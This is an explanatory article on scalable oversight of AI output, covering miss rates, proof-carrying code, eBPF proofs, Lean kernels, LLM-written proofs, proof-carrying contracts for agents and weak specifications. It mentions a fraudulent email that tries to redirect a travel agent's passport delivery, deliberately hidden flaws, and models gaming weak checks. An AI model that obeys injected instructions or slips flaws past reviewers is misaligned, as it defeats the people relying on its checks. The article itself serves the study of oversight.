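# Scalable Oversight of AI: Machine-Checked Proofs, Human Review and Their Limits

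## What oversight of AI output has to do

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that aims to keep the checking of AI output reliable as the output grows in volume and becomes harder to judge. Output here means anything that somebody may act on, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof, a summary of medical records or a long answer to a question. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept it. A typical reviewer today is a software engineer who reads AI-written code and decides whether it may go into a product.

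### Two definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists scalable oversight among five practical research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot's designers want, roughly, a result that would please a user who spent a few hours inspecting it. Training takes too many attempts for anyone to spend a few hours on each, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that scores well on visible dirt may have covered up a mess, or thrown out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers.

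For Amodei and colleagues, the problem is to get safe behaviour from a small number of trustworthy judgements that are hard to obtain. They suggested studying it with a system that sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, while the researchers score it on all of them. The system has to learn which easily available signals predict the trustworthy judgement, and under what conditions. In one variant, it may also request that judgement on the attempts where it would learn most.

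*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. It uses an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a group of people without medical training tries to get only sound medical advice from a language model. The model has absorbed more medical research than any single clinician, but also much outdated and mistaken material. The group is not allowed to ask a clinician or consult the medical literature, so it has no straightforward way to be certain that any given answer is right.

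The two definitions differ in what the human overseers lack. In the office example they lack time, since a person who looks for long enough reaches the right verdict. In the medical example the group lacks the knowledge to recognise a mistake, so it could spend weeks on one answer and still get it wrong. A method built for the office can treat the human verdict as the truth and use it sparingly, while a method built for the medical case has to produce a better verdict than its users would reach alone. More recent work sometimes changes the overseer as well. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) uses the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones.

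### Training signal and acceptance gate

People check AI output to train the model and to decide whether to use a particular piece of output. During training, a check produces a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes scalable oversight as providing accurate training supervision for tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. After training, a reviewer can check a piece of output and accept it, reject it or send it back before anyone uses it.

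During training, one wrong score among many thousands has little effect on a model, but if the scoring consistently misses one kind of flaw, the model learns to produce that flaw. When a check decides whether output is used, a single wrong acceptance may put a security hole into a running product.

Two numbers describe how well a check works. Its miss rate is the share of faulty outputs that it accepts, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags as faulty. Both are needed, because a check could avoid every false alarm by accepting everything, or every miss by rejecting everything. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 code changes are faulty, and that a check has a miss rate of 20 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. It catches 40 of the faulty changes but also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about 70 per cent of its warnings are wrong. How far an engineer can trust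 a warning depends partly on how common faults are. If 500 of the 1,000 changes were faulty, the same check would issue 400 correct warnings and 50 wrong ones, so about 11 per cent would be wrong.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that automated code checks need opposite priorities in training and in daily use. In training, they want the checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they tolerate false alarms. These checks can also use extra information about the task. An automated reviewer in daily use has to work from incomplete instructions and guess what the programmer intended, and engineers will bypass it if it is slow or noisy. For daily use, the team therefore accepted somewhat more missed mistakes in exchange for fewer false alarms. They also warn against using one check for both purposes, because a model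 trained hard against it may learn overcautious or stylised habits that make its code harder to review.

Trębacz and colleagues express the trade-off at the gate as a sum. For a comment that has probability *p* of being right, the expected benefit is

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

where *S* is the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of having a person verify it, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. Some invented figures show how it behaves. If a correct comment saves 60 minutes, verification takes 5 and a false alarm costs 15, the comment is worth making once it has about a 27 per cent chance of being right. A remark on style that saves only 10 minutes would need an 80 per cent chance. In training no person verifies each comment, so *V* falls to nothing. If a false alarm then costs the equivalent of one minute, a 2 per cent chance of saving an hour is already enough.

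### Too hard to judge, or too much to read

Oversight can fall behind because there is more output than anyone can read, or because the output is too difficult for the reviewer. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both causes: the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of AI behaviour. These causes correspond fairly closely to the definitions of 2016 and 2022.

More reviewers, or a good rule for choosing what they read, can help when there is too much output to review. Neither helps when no available reviewer could recognise the fault. In that case, somebody has to change the form of the output so that it can be checked, or give the reviewer help from another system.

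Most of the difficulty in overseeing AI output so far seems to have come from its volume. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, wrote that people at Anthropic sometimes needed a model's help to understand long records of what another model had done, because that model was "doing a lot of stuff". None of it was fundamentally beyond a person's ability to oversee. Leike (January 2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, also wrote that researchers could still read and understand what their models produced. Leike expected many current methods to no longer work the same way once this changes, since researchers would then be improving a score that they could neither inspect nor fully trust.

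Models have advanced since both of these assessments, and the volume of their output has grown. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that this volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. At the time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were reporting that AI wrote at least three quarters of their new code. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. In a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz defined the goal of scalable oversight as making people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

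Software agents, which carry out many steps on their own, add to the work of oversight. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines such systems partly as ones that act far more often than people check them, so an error may persist through many steps before anyone sees it.

The order that Bodkin and colleagues propose is plausible for code but need not hold in every field. Only a handful of reviewers may be able to check a three-page proof in a narrow area of mathematics. A large volume of output can also become difficult to review, even when each piece is simple. Every line of a very large code change may be easy to understand, while the fault lies in how two distant parts of the program interact. A reviewer who has stopped reading most of the code is unlikely to notice such a fault.

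### Why checking can be easier than producing

Oversight depends on the fact that judging a piece of work often takes much less skill and effort than doing it. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. The simplest way to find them is to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, which works at the twenty-third prime, 83. Someone given the answer "83 and 97" can confirm it with one multiplication.

As numbers grow, finding their factors gets harder much faster than checking them does. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Multiplying its two factors, of about 135 digits each, by the school method takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop completes in far less than a second. For RSA-2048, a number of the size that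 protects real communications, the same check would take about five times as much work. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, estimates that finding the factors would be roughly 35 billion times harder than for RSA-896.

Multiplying the factors also gives the same result no matter who found them, so a reviewer need not understand the search or trust the AI system that helped with it. Ideally, every task would have this property, and part of the work of oversight is to bring other tasks closer to it. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that preparation can make checking easier. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but once somebody has written a good set of tests, a computer can run them against any number of candidate programs.

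Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. A proof requires a specification, a statement in formal logic of what the program must do or must never do. For a program that sorts lists, the specification might be that the result is always in ascending order and contains exactly the items of the original list. The program's author, human or AI, then supplies a formal proof that the program meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic. As with factoring, the search for the proof may be long and hard to follow, but checking it is still mechanical.

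*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) argues that evaluation is easier than production in many areas of human activity, including sport, consumer goods and academic research. Some of its evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77 per cent of the time. However, two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on more than 60 per cent of them, and agreement between reviewers does not show that they are right.

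The evidence for code is more direct. Trębacz and colleagues gave their AI reviewer a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, and it still found a large share of the severe faults that people had confirmed. However, that share does not account for faults that nobody had found. The reviewer's performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as they reduced its computation.

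Leike also named conditions under which the advantage may shrink or vanish. A deliberately hidden flaw is harder to find than an honest mistake. If the reviewer is afraid to run a program because of what it might do, writing a new one could be easier than finding the flaw in the old one.

### When checking is as hard as doing

Suppose a ministry asks an AI system how raising the pension age by two years would affect employment over the next twenty years. The system returns a figure and forty pages of reasoning. A reviewer can confirm the arithmetic and look up the cited statistics. But the figure also rests on assumptions about migration, health, wages and the decisions of later governments. To judge whether these are reasonable, the reviewer has to weigh the same evidence and build much the same forecast. If the two forecasts differ, the reviewer still does not know which is wrong, and if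 they agree, they may share a mistaken assumption.

The ministry cannot do this check by waiting to see what happens, because it needs to decide now. Even after twenty years, it will have seen only what happened with the reform, not what would have happened without it. Wei gives a similar example from nutrition. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but establishing whether it benefits the general population would take years.

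Many of the questions people most want advice on are more like the forecast than the factoring problem. Leike reported in 2026 that Anthropic's researchers had made little progress on hard tasks without clear-cut answers, although their scalable oversight work had focused on such tasks for much of 2025. They did not know why, but their best guess was that additional reasoning did not help on the tasks for which they had reliable answers to compare against.

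Which check to use therefore depends on the output. The table includes two kinds of help for the reviewer. An AI reviewer is a model that looks for faults. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner.

| Kind of output | Kind of check | Condition it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Program that people can safely run | Tests | The tests cover the cases that matter |
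| Program or theorem that must hold in every case | Formal proof and proof checker | The specification states what people actually want |
| Short piece of work within the reviewer's field | Human reading | The reviewer has the time and knowledge to find the faults |
| Long piece of work that an expert could judge part by part | AI-assisted reading | The AI reviewer has low miss and false alarm rates, and the person still exercises judgement |
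| Answer that the reviewer cannot check directly | Debate | The judge finds the true answer more convincing than the false one when both sides argue well |

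## How proof-carrying code works

Proof-carrying code is a program delivered with a formal proof that it meets the recipient's specification. The recipient checks the proof and does not need to trust whoever wrote the program. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, described the method for an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices. Some applications run faster if the kernel runs some of their code, but a fault in that code can then overwrite any memory on the machine. The method works the same way when the untrusted author is an AI system rather than another programmer, as it was in 1996.

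### What the recipient and the producer do

The recipient first publishes a safety policy. The policy includes a verification-condition generator, which is a procedure that computes a logical formula from a program, and a list of axioms and rules that a proof may use. It also includes a precondition, which states what the recipient guarantees when it starts the program. For example, the recipient might guarantee that a certain register (a storage slot inside the processor) holds the address of a certain piece of data.

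The producer runs the generator on the program to obtain a formula that Necula and Lee call the safety predicate. It means that if the precondition holds at the start, the program will never take an unsafe step. The producer then proves the formula, using any available tools, and attaches the proof to the program.

The recipient recomputes the safety predicate from the program it received. The proof checker then tests whether the attached proof is valid and its conclusion is exactly this predicate. If so, the recipient runs the program without further safety checks. Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages of C code, and they noted that programmers who distrusted it could easily write their own.

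The recipient computes the formula afresh, which protects against tampering. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula will normally change, and the old proof will no longer match it. An altered proof either breaks a rule or proves some other formula. Someone who alters both might produce a valid proof for the new program, but then the new program also satisfies the policy. A digital signature gives a weaker assurance, because it shows only where a program came from, and a company can sign an unsafe program.

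### The backward rules

Necula and Lee define safety with an idealised version of the processor. It runs programs as the real one does, except that it stops before any memory access that the policy forbids. The predicate rd(*a*) means that a program may read address *a*, and wr(*a*) means that it may write there. According to their safety theorem, a program with a proved safety predicate never makes the idealised processor stop early. The real processor therefore runs the program in the same way without performing the checks.

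The generator works from the last instruction back to the first. For each instruction, it computes the condition that must hold just before that instruction runs. In the table, *Q* is the condition for the next instruction and *m* is the memory. The notation *Q*[*x* ← *e*] means *Q* with *e* in place of *x*.

| Instruction | Condition that must hold before it |
|---|---|
| Load register *d* from address *s* + *n* | rd(*s* + *n*) ∧ *Q*[*d* ← sel(*m*, *s* + *n*)] |
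| Store register *s* at address *d* + *n* | wr(*d* + *n*) ∧ *Q*[*m* ← upd(*m*, *d* + *n*, *s*)] |
| Branch: if *s* is zero, jump ahead | (*s* = 0 ⇒ condition at the jump's target) ∧ (*s* ≠ 0 ⇒ *Q*) |
| Return | The postcondition, which states what must hold at the end |

Here sel(*m*, *a*) is the content of address *a* in memory *m*, and upd(*m*, *a*, *v*) is the memory after the program has written *v* to that address. The load rule requires that the address be readable and replaces *d* in the later condition with sel(*m*, *a*), because anything that must be true of *d* after the load must be true of the memory content before it. The store rule does the same for memory. The branch rule covers both paths because the generator can't determine which one the program will take.

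### A worked example

In Necula and Lee's example, a kernel keeps a table with one entry for each running application. An entry consists of a tag and, 8 bytes further on, a data word. The application may read both, but may overwrite the data word only if the tag is not zero. Before starting the application's code, the kernel puts the address of the right entry in register r0. The precondition is

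(r0 mod 2⁶⁴ = r0) ∧ rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (sel(*m*, r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8))

The first part means that r0 holds a valid 64-bit number. In the last part, sel(*m*, r0) is the tag. The postcondition is "true" because this policy has no requirements at the end of execution.

Consider a program that copies the tag into the data word if it is allowed to:

1. Load r2 from address r0.
2. If r2 is zero, skip the next instruction.
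3. Store r2 at address r0 + 8.
4. Return.

Before instruction 4 the condition is "true". Instruction 3 adds the requirement wr(r0 + 8). For instruction 2 the branch rule gives

(r2 = 0 ⇒ true) ∧ (r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8))

The first half always holds, which leaves r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8). Instruction 1 loads the tag into r2, so the load rule puts the tag in place of r2 and adds its own requirement. The condition for the whole program is therefore

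rd(r0) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8))

The safety predicate is the claim that the precondition implies this condition, whatever the registers and memory contain. The proof is short because both halves of the condition already appear in the precondition. It assumes the precondition, extracts those two parts and joins them.

Deleting instruction 2 makes the program always write. The same rules then give rd(r0) ∧ wr(r0 + 8). The precondition does not imply this condition, because it permits writing only if the tag is not zero. An entry with a zero tag and a read-only data word satisfies the precondition but violates the condition. The new safety predicate is therefore false, and no proof that follows sound rules can establish it. Attaching the old proof doesn't help, because it proves the old formula.

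If somebody instead changes instruction 3 to store r7 rather than r2, the safety predicate stays the same, so the old proof is still valid and the altered program passes the check. The program now writes a different value into the data word, which this policy allows. The proof shows only that the program obeys the policy, so a policy that omits an important requirement will also let harmful changes pass.

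Necula and Lee's own program for this policy adds one to the data word. Its seven instructions are ordered for speed. The program reaches the tag by adding 8 to the tag's address and then subtracting 8, so the proof also needs an arithmetic rule for cancelling the two 8s. Their checker validated the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee measured proving and checking times on four packet filters, small programs that examine each incoming network packet and decide whether to pass it to an application. The policy allowed a filter to read the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which rules out endless loops. The filters were 8 to 47 instructions long. When the automatic prover worked without help, it found a proof in about 5 to 10 seconds. Checking a proof was thousands of times faster, at about 1 to 3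 milliseconds.

The filters then ran without any added safety checks. Necula and Lee compared them with three other ways of running untrusted filters, using 200,000 packets recorded on a busy university network. The last column of the table is for the filter that looks for a given destination port. It gives the number of packets after which the filter's greater speed had made up for the time spent checking its proof.

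| Rival method | How it enforces safety | Speed | Packets to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSD Packet Filter | An interpreter checks each memory access as the filter runs | About 10 times slower than the proof-carrying filters | 1,200 |
| Modula-3, a safe programming language | The compiler restricts the program and inserts checks | Slower than the proof-carrying filters | 10,500 |
| Software fault isolation | A tool inserts checks into the machine code | Proof-carrying filters about 25 per cent faster | 28,000 |

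The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even the slowest of these break-even points came after half a minute. The proof-carrying filters probably beat the Modula-3 filters partly because they were written in hand-tuned machine code. The comparison with software fault isolation is fairer in this respect, because it used the same hand-written filters with checks added. There the proof saved only about 0.06 microseconds per packet. More importantly, software fault isolation can keep a program inside a region of memory but can't enforce a rule such as the one about the tag.

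### Why writing the proofs was the obstacle

No procedure can find a proof for every safe program. Necula and Lee called their prover a toy. It sometimes stopped until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than zero is also at least zero. The packet filters were easier to prove safe because they were short and had no loops.

The simple backward calculation does not work for a loop, because the generator would have to go round it again and again. The usual remedy is a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. For a loop that reads through a packet, the invariant might be that the current position lies between the packet's start and its end. The proof has to show that the invariant holds on entry, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that it makes every memory access in the loop safe. Each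 of these steps requires only a calculation without loops.

Somebody still has to find the invariant, which must be strong enough to justify the memory accesses but weak enough for the loop to preserve. Necula and Lee wrote an eight-instruction loop for a routine that computes network packet checksums. The routine ran twice as fast as the standard C version, and the checker validated it in 3.6 milliseconds, but their prover could not find the invariant, so they had to write it by hand. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

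Proofs can also become very large. The branch rule copies the condition for the code after a branch into both paths, so each branch in a sequence can double the size of the formula. Twenty branches in a row could produce about a million copies of the final condition. Adding invariants between the branches keeps the pieces small, but those invariants have to be written too.

The producer can sometimes avoid a difficult proof by adding a check to the program. In the worked example, the branch tests the tag, so the proof does not have to show what the tag is. The check takes time whenever the program runs, which gives up some of the speed that the proof was meant to provide.

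### A recent version in Linux

Linux accepts small programs into its kernel in a format called eBPF, which grew out of the BSD Packet Filter. The kernel's verifier has to work out whether a program is safe without a proof from the producer, and it sometimes rejects safe programs because its analysis is coarse. *bpf* (Sun, 2025), a set of proposed changes to Linux, lets the kernel request a proof when the verifier gets stuck. A solver with more than 500,000 lines of code searches for the proof outside the kernel, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel validates it. With these changes, the kernel could accept 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The largest proof was 8.4 megabytes, and the checker took at most about three seconds to validate it.

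Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) work through one such proof in *Keel*. A program writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte space. If the first takes up *u* bytes, the program limits the second to 800 − *u* bytes. The Linux verifier tracks the second record's starting point and length separately. Each can be as large as 800, so the verifier calculates that the record might end at byte 1,600. The proof assumes that the record ends beyond byte 800 and derives a contradiction from *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. The proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes, and 20 of the steps only handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. A fault in the proof checker would expose the whole kernel, so Cai and colleagues also built their own checker and proved it correct.

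A solver can find these proofs without help because each one concerns a single path through a program and numbers of fixed size. Proofs about loops also need loop invariants. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) presents a prototype in which a program outside the kernel finds these invariants and sends them with the proof. The kernel's checker then only has to confirm that they hold. So far the prototype handles a limited set of eBPF programs.

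### Proof assistants with a small kernel

For most theorems, and for most programs that do something complicated, no solver finds the proof on its own. People and AI systems write these proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq. The part of a proof assistant that checks proofs is also called its kernel, but it is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.

Lean separates finding a proof from checking it, much as Necula and Lee did. Its users write proofs with tactics, commands that fill in routine steps or search for a longer argument. According to Lean's reference manual, each tactic produces a proof in the system's core language, which a minimal kernel then checks. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof or produce one that the kernel rejects, but it can't make a false theorem pass.

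Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* distinguishes two ways of building such a kernel. In Lean and Rocq, the tactics write out the whole proof as text that a separate program can check later. In the other design, used by the proof assistant Isabelle, the software can create a theorem only by calling a few trusted functions, one for each rule of the logic. Proofs written out as text are better suited to being sent by an untrusted producer to a recipient, who can check them with a program of the recipient's choice.

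In late November 2026, Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, listed 36 entries, some of them variants of one another. One of its test files is a 1.5-gigabyte proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow. The official checker takes about 11 minutes of computing time to check it, and the fastest entry takes about 16 seconds. Running several checkers also helps catch faults, because when two disagree about a proof, at least one is faulty.

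A valid proof is of little use if it proves the wrong statement. In the 1996 system, the recipient avoided this by computing the safety predicate itself. Lean's documentation recommends a similar precaution for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". The recipient writes the theorem in a trusted file, and a tool called Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment. Comparator then checks the proof again outside that environment and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file.

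### Proofs from language models

An AI system that can write the proofs might ease the obstacle of 1996. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) describes an early prototype that asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, for code together with a proof of safety. The code was in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The user picked a safety property from a list, such as that no file path may contain two dots in a row. Two dots move a path up to the enclosing folder, so an attacker can use them to reach files outside the folder that a program is supposed to stay in.

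The prototype allowed the generated code to access files only through a fixed set of functions. Each function had preconditions that ruled out unsafe use, and the code had to include a proof that every call met them. If the verifier rejected the code, the prototype returned the error messages to GPT-4, for up to five attempts. In the only case that Kamran and colleagues reported, GPT-4 had to join a file name to a folder path. It succeeded on the first attempt, which used about 3,350 tokens (word fragments) and cost 11 cents. When asked for the same function in Python without a proof, GPT-4 wrote code that an attacker could exploit.

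The experiment covered one small task, so it shows only that the arrangement can work. Kamran and colleagues also translated the safety properties into preconditions by hand. GPT-4 met those preconditions partly by adding preconditions to its own function, so the code that calls the function must supply a clean file name. Models have since become much better at writing proofs, including proofs about large programs.

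Dafny also differs from proof-carrying code in what the recipient has to trust. Dafny translates the program into questions for a large automatic solver and relies on the answers, whereas proof-carrying code passes a finished proof to a small checker. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system that removes much of this reliance for Verus, a similar verifier for the programming language Rust. The system accepts a solver's answer only if it comes with a certificate that a verified checker accepts. AI agents wrote all of the system's code and proofs, and a person reviewed the specifications.

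A small example from Philipp shows what such a certificate contains. Suppose that *x* and *y* can each be true or false, and that a solver reports that no choice satisfies all of these conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

Anyone could check a solution by trying it out, but the solver reported that none exists, so the certificate lists the steps that lead to a contradiction. The first step uses conditions 1 and 2 to show that *x* must be true. If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true, and condition 2 would then fail. The second step combines this result with conditions 3 and 4. Since *x* is true, condition 3 makes *y* true, and condition 4 fails. The checker only has to look up the conditions named at each step, so it never searches for anything. Philipp's system certified all 3,726 solver answers behind 20 Rust packages in this way.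 Each result also comes with a list of the assumptions it still depends on.

### Certificates for answers and actions

Several proposals from 2026 extend the idea from programs to other kinds of AI output. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) calls its version proof-carrying output. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a program can evaluate. For signed inputs *x*, an AI system's answer *y* complies if φ(*x*, *y*) = 1. The system returns its answer with a formal proof that it complies, and the recipient checks the proof before acting on the answer.

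For a tax return, *x* would contain the signed income statements, *y* the tax due, and φ the relevant part of the tax code. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, self-driving vehicles and online recommendations, using Rocq and logics for statements about time. Before acting, the recipient also records a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer and proof in a ledger that nobody can rewrite, so an auditor can later confirm which proof the recipient had at the time.

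Since a program can evaluate φ, the recipient of a simple tax calculation could just repeat it. In such cases the ledger, which Avni and colleagues present as their main contribution to security, seems more useful than the proof. They also exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the rule. The tax proof would remain valid even if an employer had signed a false income statement. The pension forecast does not fit the scheme, because no authority could publish a rule that separates right forecasts from wrong ones.

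*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the method to AI agents that book, pay and send documents for other people. In its example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10 for every hotel and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate. The agent must attach a proof to each action. A program called the Airlock works out what the proof must show, checks it and only then carries out the action.

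Each tool comes with a model *D*, which describes the states *s*′ that may arise if the agent uses the tool with input *i* in state *s*. If *C* stands for the terms of the contract, the agent has to prove

(∃ *s*′: *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′)) ∧ (∀ *s*′: *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ *C*(*s*′))

for every permitted state *s* that fits what the agent can see. The second half requires every possible result to respect the contract. It plays the same part as the backward rules do for machine instructions. Without the first half, the agent could use a tool in a situation that the model does not cover, where "every possible result" would be an empty set and the proof would be trivial.

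In the example, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries to obey, but the statement it would have to prove is false, so the Airlock does not send the passport, even though it cannot recognise fraud. The protection depends on *D* describing the tools correctly. Some terms of the contract also cannot be proved. To rate the hotels, for example, the parties agree on a language model and a prompt, and the contract treats the model's answer as true.

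The recipient of a proof usually sees everything the proof refers to, which may be a problem if that includes private data. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes short cryptographic certificates that let the recipient check that an agent's action follows an agreed policy, without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all the data behind the action.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a related scheme on an agent that works with files. Lean had to confirm that each proposed action met a set of written conditions before the agent could carry it out. The scheme blocked 67 per cent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had planted, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 per cent. The scheme blocked no legitimate actions. The unsafe actions it missed had met every condition, because the conditions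 did not cover the harm those actions would do.

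## Writing down what the proof must show

Human judgement enters a machine-checked proof mainly through the specification, and no proof checker can check whether the specification matches what somebody wanted. Some requirements may be impossible to express in formal logic, and people can get the others wrong by making the specification too strong or too weak. If it is too strong, it rejects correct programs, which people tend to notice because they can't find a proof for a program that works. If it is too weak, it accepts incorrect programs, which is easy to overlook because the proof succeeds.

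### Preconditions and postconditions

In Necula and Lee's worked example, the precondition contained most of the specification, and the postcondition was simply "true". A specification of what a program computes also needs a postcondition that relates the output to the input. In Dafny, the language that Kamran and colleagues used, the keyword "requires" introduces a precondition and "ensures" a postcondition. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to *n*. Its specification requires *n* ≥ 0 and ensures that the result equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The program uses a loop, but the specification doesn't require one, so a program that calculated the formula directly would also pass.

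A precondition that excludes too many inputs makes the proof easier and less useful. If this one required *n* = 0, a program that always returned 0 would pass. If it required *n* to be both above and below zero, every program would pass, because there would be no permitted inputs to fail on. Such a proof is called vacuous because it is valid but establishes nothing about what the program does.

### A narrow safety property or the full behaviour

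Whoever writes a specification also has to decide how much of the program's behaviour it should cover. Necula and Lee's policy for packet filters covered only memory access and jumps. They wrote it once and used it for all four of their filters, but a filter that rejected every packet would also have met it.

Full functional correctness means that the postcondition accepts the right outputs and no others. Requiring it would rule out the useless filter, but every program would then need its own specification. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, wrote such specifications for 164 short programming exercises, which took experts several person-weeks. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 problems from programming competitions, each with a Rust program, a specification and a proof. The median program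 has 33 lines, the median specification 26 and the median proof 94. For programs this small, reading the specification instead of the code saves a reviewer little reading, although the specification may be easier to judge because it leaves out the algorithm.

Even a full functional specification normally leaves out speed and memory use. Breen and colleagues' system produced verified programs for 75 of 100 easy competition problems. When they translated these into Python and ran the original tests, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. None failed by giving a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from the translation, but the system could also choose slow algorithms that were easier to verify.

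The narrow property may be enough for a kernel extension, since a useless filter harms only the application that installed it. But a program that calculates wages could follow every memory rule and still get everyone's wages wrong.

### One specification in three drafts

Suppose that the requirement is to return the maximum of a list of whole numbers. Let *a*[*i*] stand for the items of the list and *r* for the result. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use this task to show how a weak specification can pass a verifier. Their weak version amounts to

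*r* ≥ 0

A program that returns 0 for every list meets this draft. Given [5, 3, 7], it returns 0, and the proof is still valid. The draft is also too strong, because a correct program returns −2 for [−4, −2] and so would not meet it.

The next draft requires that no element be larger than the result:

∀ *i*: *a*[*i*] ≤ *r*

Returning 0 for [5, 3, 7] no longer works, but a program could ignore the signs of the numbers and add them. For that list it would return 15. No element of any list can exceed this sum, so the program meets the draft on every input.

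The third draft adds that the result must be in the list:

(∀ *i*: *a*[*i*] ≤ *r*) ∧ (∃ *i*: *a*[*i*] = *r*)

The specification now rejects 15 and accepts only 7. It allows at most one result for any list. If *r* and *s* both satisfy it for the same list, then *r* ≤ *s*, because *r* is in the list and no element exceeds *s*. Likewise, *s* ≤ *r*, so they are equal. The added condition would not be enough by itself, since a program that always returned the first element would meet it.

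An empty list has no element that could equal *r*, so no program can meet the third draft on every input. The author can either add a precondition that the list is not empty or choose a special result for an empty list. The English requirement doesn't settle which, so somebody has to decide what the program's users would want.

The same pattern appears in real software. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote a specification for a bug that cut off parts of some histograms in the plotting library Matplotlib. The specification requires every point of the plot to lie inside a box, and each of the box's four sides to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, an enormous box would satisfy the specification.

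### How well models write specifications

Xie and colleagues asked ten models to write specifications from the English descriptions of the problems in their benchmark. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 48.31 per cent in the original results of May 2026, which Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) also cite in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. On the current version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scores 57.16 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 is second, with 27.24 per cent. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51 per cent of the same problems, so it usually understood the task but often failed to express it in logic.

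Yang and colleagues report a lower figure, but their method limits how high a score can go. They gave six models from 2025 or earlier a description and a correct program for each exercise, and asked for a specification in Rocq. A model then had to prove that the specification accepted each of the known correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 of 164 specifications (28.05 per cent) passing every stage. However, when it tried to prove that specifications written by experts accepted the correct answers, it succeeded for only 50 of 164. The score therefore partly reflects weak proving, and also poor command of Rocq, since 36 of Gemini's specifications did not compile.

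All 46 specifications that accepted the correct answers also rejected the wrong answers they were tested on. This suggests that specifications for simple exercises are seldom too weak, but the result is probably too favourable, because Yang and colleagues tried only ten wrong answers per exercise and their hard proving stage had already removed most specifications. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a result for the same set of exercises in which only 39.5 per cent of the GPT-5 specifications that raised no false alarm on the correct program rejected every faulty variant of it.

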